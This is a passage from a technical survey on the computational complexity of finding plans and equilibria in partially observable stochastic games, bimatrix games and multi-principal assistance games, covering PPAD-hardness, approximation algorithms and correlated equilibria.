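| The player arguing for "yes" forgets things, the other doesn't | NEXP |

A forgetful player is like a team, because when the second member of a team acts, the team has in effect forgotten what only the first member saw. So replacing one player with a team changes the complexity class from EXP to NEXP here as well.

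For players who remember everything, Feige and Kilian showed that the EXP result holds even if the value is always at least 2/3 or at most 1/3, provided the game can have polynomially many rounds. With one round, the class drops to PSPACE. Approximating the value can also be much easier than computing it exactly when each player makes just one choice and a Boolean circuit computes the payoff. According to *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games*, computing the exact value of such a game is EXP-hard, but approximating it is complete for a version of S₂ᴾ, a class inside PSPACE.

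These lower bounds don't establish how hard POSGs are when written as full tables, because the tables are too small to give each of the referee's configurations its own state. A referee with logarithmic memory would be a closer match. In *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz show that such referees can judge debates for every problem in PSPACE. However, their debaters use deterministic strategies, and only one debater can hide messages from the other.

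For full tables, the value problem is PSPACE-hard, because a POMDP is the special case in which Ben has nothing to do. Whether it is also EXP-hard seems to be open. A construction that reveals positions bit by bit, as in the tiling game, might prove that it is. *Partial Observation Stochastic Games* reports EXP-completeness for a different question, whether a player can win with certainty or with positive probability.

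An exponential-time method is also far from practical. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) still describes these games as a major challenge, because planning backwards doesn't carry over easily from games in which both players see the state.

### How good can an equilibrium be?

Most households are neither teams with a shared payoff nor two agents with opposed payoffs. For them, a natural question is whether some equilibrium gives each agent i at least a given payoff gᵢ.

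Finding the best equilibrium of a POSG is NEXP-hard. A Dec-POMDP is a POSG with shared payoffs, so its best equilibrium is the best joint plan, which is already NEXP-hard to find. The approximation result for Dec-POMDPs carries over to POSGs for the same reason.

The upper bound is also NEXP. We can guess a randomised policy for each agent, compute each agent's payoff, and check that no agent would gain by deviating. Each check involves one agent, with the others' policies fixed, so it takes at most exponential time. With three or more agents we have to allow a tiny error, because in some games every equilibrium has irrational probabilities, which can't be written exactly as fractions.

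So conflict seems to add nothing to the difficulty. To see its effect alone, we can look at games without private information, in which two players each make one choice and a table lists the payoffs. If the players share a payoff, we look for the largest number in the table. If the game is zero-sum, we can solve it with a linear program. But if the two players' payoffs can be related in any way, it is NP-complete to decide whether there is an equilibrium with given minimum payoffs, as Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 and Conitzer and Sandholm in 2008.

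Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, use a construction that shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula with three variables. It is made up of clauses, and each clause is true if at least one of its literals is true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Two players each name a literal, a variable or a clause, and a player's payoff is as follows:

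| The player names | The other names | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A literal | A literal | 2, or −1 if one is the negation of the other |
| A variable | A literal | 0 if the literal is that variable or its negation, otherwise 3 |
| A clause | A literal | 0 if the literal is in that clause, otherwise 3 |
| Anything | A variable or a clause | −1 |

Suppose some assignment makes the formula true. If both players choose at random among its three true literals, each gets 2. A player who instead names a clause gets 0 at least a third of the time and 3 otherwise, so they average at most 2 and have no reason to switch. If the assignment leaves some clause false, a player can get 3 by naming that clause, so this is not an equilibrium. The other payoffs rule out any different way for both players to get 2, so an equilibrium that gives each player 2 exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

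This game always has a bad equilibrium in which both players name clauses and get −1, so finding an equilibrium is easy but finding a good one is hard.

Schoenebeck and Vadhan apply the same construction to games in which a circuit computes the payoffs. The formula can then be exponentially long, and deciding whether it has a solution is NEXP-complete, so finding how good an equilibrium can be is NEXP-hard. If we accept a fixed error, the problem drops to Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Σ₂ᴾ is NP with access to an NP solver, and it lies inside PSPACE. The problem becomes easier because each player can get close to an equilibrium by randomising over a small number of choices, each with a short description. In a POSG, a single policy may be exponentially long, so this argument doesn't apply.

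### Teams on game trees

Another way to separate the causes of difficulty is to write the whole game out as a tree and measure running time against the size of the tree. This removes the exponential cost of unrolling the POSG. Carminati and colleagues study zero-sum games of this kind between teams whose members can talk beforehand but not during the game. If the teams are allowed a very small error, the results are:

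| Who plays | With a shared secret coin | With separate coins |
|---|---|---|
| Player against player | P | P |
| Team against player | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Team against team | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm can solve with the help of an NP solver. It lies between NP and Σ₂ᴾ. (For one player against another, it makes no difference which coins they use.)

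A team without an opponent already faces an NP-hard problem on a tree, so adding a single opponent doesn't raise the complexity class, but adding a second team does. The problem is probably easier if the members of each team share a secret coin than if they randomise separately, even though the coin gives them more strategies. Mixtures of joint plans form a convex set, as in the game between two individuals, whereas separate randomisation brings back local optima that are not global.

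The same paper also tests its algorithm on small poker games in which two partners play against one player. The algorithm keeps track of what the partners might know, and the computation it needs can grow exponentially with k, a measure of how much their information differs. It solved a version of Leduc poker with 1.3 million nodes and k = 4 in about 43 seconds, including setup, but ran out of memory on a version of Kuhn poker with only 33,001 nodes and k = 24. An older method solved that Kuhn game in under two seconds but hadn't solved the Leduc game after six hours, so which games are hard in practice also depends on the algorithm.

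### Does competition add complexity?

The table below compares the questions. Unrolling a POSG into a game tree makes it exponentially larger, so each upper bound for trees gives an upper bound for POSGs that is one exponential higher. P becomes EXP, NP becomes NEXP, and Σ₂ᴾ becomes NEXP^NP. Lower bounds for POSGs need separate proofs.

| Question | Finite-horizon POSG | Game written out as a tree |
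|---|---|---|
| What is the best plan for a team? | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is there a plan that gives everyone a positive payoff? | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Does a team have a fixed plan that beats one opponent? | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Does a team have a fixed plan that beats another team? | NEXP^NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| What is a zero-sum game between two players worth? | In EXP and PSPACE-hard | P |
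| What is a zero-sum game between two teams worth, if each has a shared secret coin? | In EXP^NP and NEXP-hard | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Is there an equilibrium with given minimum payoffs? | NEXP-complete | NP-complete for two players |

The table only partly supports the title of Goldsmith and Mundhenk's paper, *Competition adds complexity*. Replacing a partner with an opponent makes planning easier if both sides can randomise, and adding one opponent to a team leaves the problem in the same class. The complexity rises to NEXP^NP when a team has to beat another team. Goldsmith and Mundhenk themselves wrote that they "needed teamwork" to get their result.

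An opposing team can do more than a single opponent because its members may have a joint reply that is itself hard to find, and the first team has to be safe from all such replies. The extra difficulty therefore comes from the combination of conflict and divided information, some of which is now divided among the opposing team's members.

Conflict can still make a problem hard without any private information. In payoff tables, finding a good equilibrium is NP-complete, although finding the best plan for a team is trivial. In POSGs this added difficulty doesn't show up in the complexity class, because planning for a team is already NEXP-complete.

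## Computing or approximating a Nash equilibrium

Finding a Nash equilibrium that gives everyone at least a certain payoff is hard even when the whole game fits into a table. If any equilibrium will do, however low its payoffs, a team with a shared payoff can choose the combination of actions with the largest payoff in the table, and two opponents in a zero-sum game can use a linear program. Neither method works when people's interests partly agree and partly conflict.

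Letting people improve their choices in turn can go on forever without reaching an equilibrium. Suppose Ana wants to spend the evening in the same room as Ben, and Ben wants to be alone. If both start in the kitchen, Ben moves to the garden, Ana follows him, Ben goes back to the kitchen, and so on. This couldn't happen with a shared payoff, because every move would raise the payoff for both, and the payoff table has only finitely many numbers. Ana and Ben have an equilibrium in which each tosses a coin to pick a room. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, but the proof doesn't provide a fast way to find one.

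### Why the problem isn't classed as NP-complete

Computing a Nash equilibrium is a search problem in which the input is the game's payoff tables and the output is an equilibrium. Because an equilibrium always exists, the problem is almost certainly not as hard as solving logical formulas, which is NP-complete.

To see why, suppose one fast procedure could turn any formula into a game, and another could turn any equilibrium of that game into either a solution of the formula or the answer "no solution". A formula with no solution would still produce a game with an equilibrium, and anyone could quickly check that it is an equilibrium and that it translates into "no solution". The equilibrium would therefore be a short proof that the formula can't be solved. Every unsolvable formula would have such a proof, so NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, which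 most theorists doubt.

(The argument doesn't apply to equilibria with minimum payoffs, since a game may not have one.)

### The end-of-line problem

Christos Papadimitriou defined a class for problems like this in 1994 and called it PPAD, for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs". In its central problem, arrows connect a huge number of nodes. Each node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. Given one node where a line starts, the task is to find any other node where a line starts or ends.

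The line that begins at the known start must end somewhere. Following its arrows never leads back to a node we have already visited, because that node would then have one incoming arrow too many. Since there are finitely many nodes, we eventually reach one with no outgoing arrow.

The line may be extremely long. The input is two small circuits that compute the next node and the previous node for any given node. If each node's name is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ nodes, and following a line through all of them at a billion steps per second would take about 40 trillion years. The end of any other line would also be a solution, but we don't know where to look for one.

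PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to this one, and the PPAD-complete problems are the hardest among them. A proposed end is easy to check, so these problems are no harder than NP-complete problems, and we can solve them all in polynomial time if P equals NP. But a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't show that the PPAD-complete problems are hard.

Equilibria of two-player games fit this pattern. Lemke and Howson published an algorithm in 1964 that ignores the equilibrium condition for one chosen action. The strategy pairs that meet all the other conditions form lines. The algorithm follows the line that starts at an artificial point where nobody plays anything, and every other end of a line is an equilibrium. This is often quick, but in some games the line is exponentially long.

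### Games that do arithmetic

To show that equilibria are as hard to find as ends of lines, we also have to turn every end-of-line problem into a game. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou first did this for four players, and a proof for three soon followed. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then did it for two. Their paper with Shang-Hua Teng, *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), gives the full result, which is that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete.

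The proofs represent numbers as probabilities. For example, suppose we want Ben to cook exactly as often as Ana does. We add a third person, Cleo, who bets on either Ana or Ben and wins 1 if that person cooks. Ben wins 1 if he cooks when Cleo bets on Ana or doesn't cook when Cleo bets on him.

In equilibrium, Ben cooks with the same probability as Ana, because any other probability would give him a reason to change it. If he cooked less often than Ana, Cleo would always bet on Ana, so Ben would want to cook every time. If he cooked more often than Ana, Cleo would always bet on him, so he would never want to cook.

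Other small games like this can add, subtract and compare numbers. Together they form a generalized circuit, whose variables lie between 0 and 1 and whose gates may be connected in loops. The task is to find values that satisfy every gate to within a small error. In *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) showed that this is PPAD-complete for any fixed error below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for errors of 1/6 or more.

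A circuit with thousands of variables would need thousands of players. The proof reduces this to two players by letting each control half of the variables and pick one of them at a time. An added game of hide-and-seek lowers the payoff of players who neglect some of their variables, so both have to spread their choices almost evenly.

The two-player problem remains hard even if a small error is allowed. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) states the theorem that finding a 1/r-approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard when each player has r actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

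Some three-player games with whole-number payoffs have only equilibria with irrational probabilities. With three or more players, finding an exact equilibrium is complete for a class called FIXP, according to *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026). FIXP contains the problems of finding a fixed point of a function built from basic arithmetic, maximum and minimum. Approximate equilibria avoid the irrational numbers, but a profile in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone may still be far from every exact equilibrium.

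### An assistant with nothing to do

These results carry over to assistants because any two-player game can be turned into a multi-principal assistance game. If Ana's payoffs are in a table A and Ben's are in a table B, we add an assistant whose only action is to wait and whose payoff is A + B. The resulting game has one state and one step, and every player knows everything about it.

The assistant can't deviate, so the three of them are in equilibrium exactly when Ana and Ben are. An algorithm that finds equilibria of multi-principal assistance games could therefore find an equilibrium of any two-player game, so the problem is PPAD-hard. With three humans, the same argument applies to any three-player game, so finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-hard.

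If the assistant served only Ana, she would just pick the largest number in her table. The same is true if Ana and Ben share a payoff. So the difficulty here comes entirely from how Ana's and Ben's payoffs relate, whereas in the tiling game it came entirely from private information.

One might object that this assistant is useless, and that the difficulty lies in what Ana and Ben do to each other directly. Perhaps the problem is easier if they affect each other only through the assistant. Neither Fickinger and colleagues, who defined the model, nor the papers on approximate equilibria settle this case. But we can adapt the argument to an assistant that always picks the option with the highest total payoff:

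1. Ana picks an action a and Ben picks an action b.
2. The assistant sees both and picks a pair (a′, b′).
3. Ana receives A(a′, b′), minus 3 if a′ differs from a. Ben receives B(a′, b′), minus 3 if b′ differs from b.

All the numbers in A and B lie between 0 and 1, so the total is at least 0 if the assistant picks the pair (a, b) that Ana and Ben chose, and at most −1 if it picks any other pair. The assistant therefore always picks (a, b), and Ana and Ben are again playing the original game, although neither one's payoff depends directly on what the other does. So this case is PPAD-hard too.

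The argument needs the assistant to respond well to every pair of actions, including pairs that never come up, which a Nash equilibrium doesn't require. The assistant could threaten to pick an option that lowers Ana's payoff by 3 points if she departs from some arbitrary plan, and threaten Ben in the same way. Any plan would then be an equilibrium, so finding one would be trivial. But an assistant built to maximise the total wouldn't carry out such a threat, because that would lower the total.

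### Games with several steps

More steps don't necessarily make an equilibrium much harder to compute. If every player sees the state and the horizon is finite, we can work backwards from the last step, solving a one-step game for each state and time. With 1,000 states and 50 steps, that makes 50,000 games. Each may be as hard to solve as any other game of its size, but the number of games grows linearly with the number of steps, not exponentially.

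With private observations, we can't split the game up like this. The standard approach is to write out the game tree, which is exponentially large in the size of the POSG, and look for an equilibrium there. Even an algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the size of the tree would take exponential time in the size of the POSG. The known exact methods for general payoffs, such as path-following in the style of Lemke and Howson, can take exponential time in the size of the tree, so they can take doubly exponential time in the size of the POSG.

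Some of this difficulty would remain even if the agents' payoffs did not conflict. If only one agent has a choice of actions, an equilibrium is an optimal plan for that agent, so finding an equilibrium of a POSG is at least as hard as solving a POMDP, which is PSPACE-complete.

### Searching small mixtures

If we accept a fixed error, say 0.1, we can find an approximate equilibrium of a game given as a payoff table in less than exponential time. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes only a few actions.

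The argument starts from an exact equilibrium, which may involve hundreds of actions. It replaces Ana's mixture with an even choice among k actions drawn at random from that mixture. Each of Ben's N options then gives him roughly the same payoff as before. The probability of a large error for any one option falls exponentially with kε², so a k proportional to (log N)/ε² is enough to keep all N payoffs close to their original values at once. The same argument applies to Ben's mixture.

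We can't draw these samples because we don't know the equilibrium. But since we know a small mixture exists, we can try all the small mixtures. This exhaustive search takes time N^(O((log N)/ε²)) (Golowich 2026, *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*).

For a fixed ε, this running time is quasipolynomial, which is slower than any polynomial but much faster than exponential. For N = 1,000, N^(log₂ N) is about 10³⁰, while 2ᴺ is about 10³⁰¹. The method is still impractical for small errors, since with ε = 0.1 the exponent (log N)/ε² is about 690, even ignoring the constant factor.

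The search doesn't help with POSGs either, because N is then the number of policies. The logarithm of N grows exponentially with the horizon, so the search takes doubly exponential time.

### What polynomial time can guarantee

For a larger error, Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou found a very simple algorithm in 2006. Ana picks any action, Ben picks his best response to it, and Ana works out her best response to Ben's choice. She then tosses a coin to choose between her two actions, while Ben sticks to his. Ana's second action is a best response to Ben's, and Ben's is a best response to her first. Each player is therefore playing a best response half the time and can gain at most 1 by switching in the other half, so neither can gain more than 1/2 on average.

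It took another 20 years to get from there to about 0.31:

| Year | Most that either player can gain | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1/2 | Mix two actions |
| 2007 | 0.382 | Sampling and linear programming |
| 2008 | 0.3393 | Reduce the larger of the two possible gains step by step |
| 2022 | 1/3 | Consider more strategies at the end |
| 2026 | 0.3095 | Better ways of mixing these strategies |

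(From 2007 on, most of these algorithms can also be off by a further error δ, which we can make as small as we like.)

The 2008 method, by Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis, repeatedly makes small changes to both players' strategies in whatever direction most reduces the larger of the two players' possible gains from switching strategies. When no direction helps, it uses information from the last step to construct a better pair of strategies. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis (2022) improved this final step in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*. A better analysis couldn't lower either algorithm's guarantee, because each algorithm does that badly on some games.

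*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gave an algorithm in October with a guarantee below 1/3. Li and Li started on the problem after Davit Gondauri sent them a preprint with a guarantee of 1/3 − 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵. They used OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which proposed the algorithm and developed the proof. Gondauri has since reduced the bound slightly further, to 0.30919.

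We can do a little better if the game is symmetric, meaning that Ana and Ben have the same actions and would swap payoffs if they swapped actions. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) reaches 1 − 1/√2, about 0.293, by solving a series of zero-sum games. Solving just the first game gives 1/3.

Write A(i, k) for what a person gets from doing i when the other does k. In the zero-sum game, one player names two actions, i and j, the other names k, and the first player wins A(i, k) − A(k, j). Let v be the value of this game. There are two cases:

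- If v is at most 1/3, Ana and Ben can both use the second player's optimal mixture. The best that either could get by deviating is at most v above the worst payoff the mixture could give them, so neither can gain more than 1/3.
- If v is above 1/3, they can both use the first player's optimal mixture for i. It earns at least 2v against itself. Since no payoff exceeds 1, neither can gain more than 1 − 2v, which is less than 1/3.

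Jaillet and Farina then improve the mixture in the second case by mixing in strategies from smaller zero-sum games. One such adjustment lowers the guarantee to 0.323, and 13 adjustments lower it to 0.3.

But Ana, Ben and an assistant with real choices make three players. A standard method turns any guarantee α for some number of players into 1/(2 − α) for one more player, so the two-player guarantee of 0.3095 becomes about 0.59 for three. In 2026, Hanyu Li, Dongchen Li and Deng used a system that combines a language model with automated analysis to find an algorithm that improves the three-player guarantee to 1/2 plus an arbitrarily small δ.

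The standard method guarantees 2/3 with four players and 3/4 with five. *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026) gives a better method for games with many players. For any σ below about 1.587, it guarantees 1 − σ/m in games with m players, provided m is large enough. The best earlier guarantees behaved like 1 − 1/m for large m. Both approach 1 as m grows, and a guarantee of 1 is worthless because every strategy profile meets it.

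### What an error of one half would mean

Suppose 0 stands for Ana's worst possible evening and 1 for her best. In a 1/2-approximate equilibrium, she might get 0.4 when she could have had 0.9 by changing her plans. She would have little reason to keep her original plans, so we couldn't predict that she would.

An error of 1/2 is even larger for the assistant than it looks, because the assistant's payoff is the sum of Ana's and Ben's. That sum runs from 0 to 2, so we have to halve it to fit the usual scale of 0 to 1, and an error of 1/2 on that scale is a full point of total payoff. The assistant could give Ben his worst possible evening when it could have given him his best without lowering Ana's payoff, and the three would still count as being in a 1/2-approximate equilibrium.

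Smaller errors can be misleading too, because their significance depends on how payoffs are scaled. If the worst possible evening includes a kitchen fire, the payoffs for all ordinary evenings might lie between 0.9 and 1. Any plan that avoids the fire is then a 0.1-approximate equilibrium, even if Ana and Ben both strongly dislike it.

An ε-approximate equilibrium also lets people sometimes take very bad actions, as long as their average payoff is within ε of the best they could get. In the coin-toss algorithm, Ana's first action may be her worst, and she takes it half the time. An ε-well-supported equilibrium is stricter, because every action that someone might take must be within ε of the best. Chen, Deng and Teng showed how to construct one from an ordinary approximate equilibrium whose error is ε²/8. For ε = 0.1, that error is 0.00125, far smaller than the polynomial-time algorithms guarantee.

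### Limits on approximation

Polynomial-time algorithms probably can't reduce the error below some constant. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, for some constant error, approximating an equilibrium of a two-player game takes roughly N^(log N) time, assuming that end-of-line problems need nearly exponential time. The search through small mixtures is therefore close to the best possible method for that error. The proof shows only that such a constant exists, so for a wide range of errors below 0.3095, nobody knows whether polynomial time is enough.

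By the one-action argument, the same limit applies to an assistant that serves two people.

PPAD-completeness doesn't settle this without an extra assumption. A quasipolynomial algorithm can find a two-player equilibrium with a constant error, so if that problem were PPAD-hard, every problem in PPAD would have a quasipolynomial algorithm. The assumption therefore has to be about how long end-of-line problems take, and assuming only that they take more than polynomial time isn't enough.

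The limit is much stricter with more players. In October, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that, under the same assumption, for every constant ε below 1 there is a number of players for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes quasipolynomial time. If the assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an error of 0.99 in games with enough players.

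The proof starts from a game G that is hard to solve to within some small error, and builds a game with many more players. Each player submits a list of action combinations from G. A scoring rule filters the lists over several rounds, and a player gets 1 if their list survives intact and 0 otherwise. The rule is strict enough to keep the players' average payoff close to 0 at all times. But unless the submitted lists reveal an approximate equilibrium of G, any player could gain nearly 1 by switching to a list that almost certainly survives. Nobody can gain that much in an ε-approximate equilibrium, so the lists there must reveal an approximate equilibrium of G.

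Hardness at an error of 0.9 requires more than ten players, because a polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an error of at most 1 − 1/p for p players. Deng and colleagues can prove hardness only for a much larger number of players. Their theorem is therefore relevant to assistants for large groups, and doesn't rule out a much better guarantee than 1/2 for two people and an assistant.

### The assumptions and where they stand

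The basic assumption is that some PPAD problems can't be solved in polynomial time. Some of the evidence comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) concerns finding a fixed point of an order-preserving function, which is a problem in PPAD. If that problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, neither do the PPAD-complete ones.

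Two stronger conjectures matter for approximation. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed the first, PCP-for-PPAD. It states that, for some small share and some small constant error, it is PPAD-hard to assign values to a generalized circuit so that all but that share of the gates hold to within that error. The share can't be very large, since Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where more than a fifth of the gates may fail.

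In a September 2026 preprint, OpenAI announced a proof of a stronger version of PCP-for-PPAD, in which the circuit is only slightly larger than the problem it encodes. Several other results assume the conjecture. For example, *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) studies a method for assigning rooms to people without real payments, in which everyone spends one unit of artificial money on chances of getting each room. It shows that, given PCP-for-PPAD, finding even roughly correct prices is PPAD-hard if people value each room at 0, 1/2 or 1. If each person has only two values, there is a fast exact method.

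If PCP-for-PPAD and the second conjecture both hold, Golowich's lower bound implies that the 1/ε² in the exponent of the running time for searching through small mixtures is almost unavoidable when ε shrinks as the game grows.

That second conjecture is PPAD-ETH, the assumption behind the results of Rubinstein and of Deng and colleagues. It takes its name from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to which solving formulas with n variables and three literals per clause takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. ETH is false. OpenAI announced the first refutation on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic found one too. Their algorithms run in time

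2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The improvement is tiny for any realistic n. With base-2 logarithms, the factor multiplying n is still about 0.97 for a million variables, and the formula also omits a constant. But the factor goes to zero as n grows, which is enough to refute ETH.

The new algorithms don't contradict PPAD-ETH, as Deng and colleagues point out. They do speed up end-of-line, because we can write an end-of-line problem as a formula with about as many variables as the circuits have gates. But under PPAD-ETH, end-of-line takes time 2^(Ω̃(n)), where n is the size of the circuits and the tilde means that we ignore factors in the exponent that are powers of log n. The new algorithms save only a factor of that kind.

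Formulas themselves may still be almost as hard to solve as ETH implied. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to a 1990 hypothesis that rules out only running times of 2^(n^(1−ε)) for constant ε > 0. They show that many lower bounds based on ETH still hold under this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent.

This matters for Golowich's result about teams. In a free game, two partners receive independent random questions, answer them separately and share a payoff. Estimating the value of their best plan takes about N^((log N)/ε²) time, the same as finding an approximate equilibrium, and Golowich showed that this is nearly optimal if ETH holds. The bound leaves room for small losses in the exponent, so it probably still holds under the older hypothesis. So in these one-step games, approximation seems to take about as long for partners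 with private information as for two people whose payoffs differ.

PPAD-ETH may be false, but approximate equilibria could still be hard to find. Rubinstein's proof turns an end-of-line problem of size n into a game with roughly 2^(√n) actions, so a polynomial-time algorithm for such games would solve end-of-line in about 2^(√n) steps. To rule out such an algorithm, we only need to assume that end-of-line takes clearly longer than that, which is a much weaker assumption than PPAD-ETH.

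## Correlated equilibria and stationary policies

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent randomises independently. If Ana and Ben can instead act on correlated random signals, such as private messages from the assistant, equilibria can be much easier to find. In games with several steps, whether they are easier to find depends on whether the agents' plans may change over time and on what each agent observes.

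### A signal before a single choice

Suppose Ana and Ben both need the assistant's help this evening, and each can insist or give way. The assistant divides its time sensibly if both give way, but gets nothing done if both insist. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben gives way | Ben insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana gives way** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ana insists** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two Nash equilibria, one person insists and the other gives way, and their payoffs total 9. In a third, each gives way with probability 2/3 and receives about 4.67 on average.

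The assistant now makes a secret random draw. With probability 1/2 it advises both people to give way, with probability 1/4 it advises only Ana to insist, and with probability 1/4 it advises only Ben to insist. Each person hears only their own advice. If Ana hears "insist", she knows that Ben heard "give way", so insisting earns her 7 rather than 6. If she hears "give way", Ben heard the same with probability 2/3, so giving way and insisting both earn her 4.67 on average, and she has no reason to disobey. Each person averages 5.25, and the total of 10.5 is higher than in any Nash equilibrium.

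Robert Aumann introduced this idea, called a correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Let μ(a) be the probability that the signal recommends the joint action a. Then μ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative a′ᵢ,

Σ μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, agents decide whether to follow the signal before they hear it. The condition therefore needs to hold only on average over all recommendations:

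Σ μ(a) · [ uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0 for every i and a′ᵢ, where the sum is over all joint actions a.

With two actions each, the definitions coincide, because someone who always insists departs from the advice only after hearing "give way". *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three actions where they differ. In a household version, Ana and Ben each choose the sofa or the floor for a film, or cancel. If either cancels, both get 2. If they choose the same place, both get 0. Otherwise the one on the sofa gets 5 and the one on the floor gets 1. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin for the sofa. Before the toss, each expects 3, more than they could get by cancelling or by always taking the sofa. After it, the loser would rather cancel. The coin toss is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium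 but not a correlated one.

If the game is given as a payoff table, a linear program can find either kind of equilibrium. The unknowns are the probabilities μ(a), and the payoffs are fixed numbers, so every condition is linear. For two people with 100 actions each, a correlated equilibrium has 10,000 unknown probabilities and 19,800 incentive conditions, which is manageable. A Nash equilibrium must also satisfy μ(a) = x(a₁) · y(a₂), because the players randomise separately, and this product of unknowns is not linear. The linear program always has a solution, since every Nash equilibrium satisfies its conditions. It can also maximise any weighted sum of payoffs, so finding the best correlated equilibrium by that measure is as easy as finding any other.

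A shared signal therefore removes the difficulty that conflicting payoffs cause in a one-step game. The payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players, but Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden showed in 2008 that polynomial time is still enough to find a correlated equilibrium in many compactly described games, as long as each player has few actions.

Players can reach an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium without a mediator. If each player keeps adjusting their play so that no fixed action would have done much better in hindsight, the distribution of their joint actions over time approaches such an equilibrium.

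### Why a clock helps

The game now goes on indefinitely, with later rewards counting less, and everyone still sees the state. A stationary policy uses the same rule whenever a state comes up, while a non-stationary one may also depend on how many steps have passed. In the correlated versions, the signal recommends a joint action at each state.

A stationary policy is short to write down and can be followed indefinitely. An assistant acting alone loses nothing by using one, because a discounted MDP always has an optimal stationary policy. An example by Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman shows that stationarity creates a circularity when there are two people. In this version, Ana and Ben share a guitar, and whoever has it can keep it or pass it on for the next evening.

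| | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has it and keeps it | 1 | 0 |
| Ana has it and passes it on | 0 | 3 |
| Ben has it and keeps it | 3 | 1 |
| Ben has it and passes it on | 0 | 0 |

Each evening counts 3/4 as much as the one before. If Ben always keeps the guitar, Ana wants to pass it to him. But if she always passes it, he wants to pass it back so that she can give it to him again. If he always passes it back, she prefers to keep it, and if she always keeps it, he prefers to keep it too. In the only stationary equilibrium, Ana passes the guitar with probability 2/3 and Ben with probability 5/12.

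If they agree on a last evening and plan backwards from it, they don't need to randomise:

| Evenings left | Ana, if she has the guitar | Ben, if he has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 2 | Passes it on | Keeps it |
| 3 | Passes it on | Passes it on |
| 4 | Keeps it | Passes it on |
| 5 | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The plan goes through the same cycle of responses but assigns each one to its own evening. With two evenings left, Ben's choice on the last evening is already settled, so Ana only has to compare 1.75 for keeping the guitar with 2.25 for passing it on. Under a stationary policy, however, the guitar's value tomorrow depends on the rule that she and Ben are trying to choose today.

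When people act at the same time, backward planning solves a linear program for each state and step. If the game is endless and each step counts γ times as much as the one before (γ is the discount factor), we can cut it off with only a small error, as with a single agent. This gives an approximate non-stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time.

This assumes that the rules are known. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) also gives an algorithm for agents who have to learn the game by playing it. It was the first algorithm to learn such a policy in a number of rounds that doesn't grow exponentially with the number of players. But for ten steps, 1,000 states, five actions per player and an error of 0.1, its bound is about 5 × 10²² rounds, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

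### The price of a stationary rule

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that approximating a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even for two players who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2. They first proved hardness for Nash equilibria. When only one player can act at each state, there are no simultaneous actions to coordinate, so a correlated policy can achieve only what separate randomisation can. A coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium in these games.

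Their proof encodes a generalized circuit, in which each variable is the probability of an action at some state. It gives two results, depending on where the equilibrium condition has to hold:

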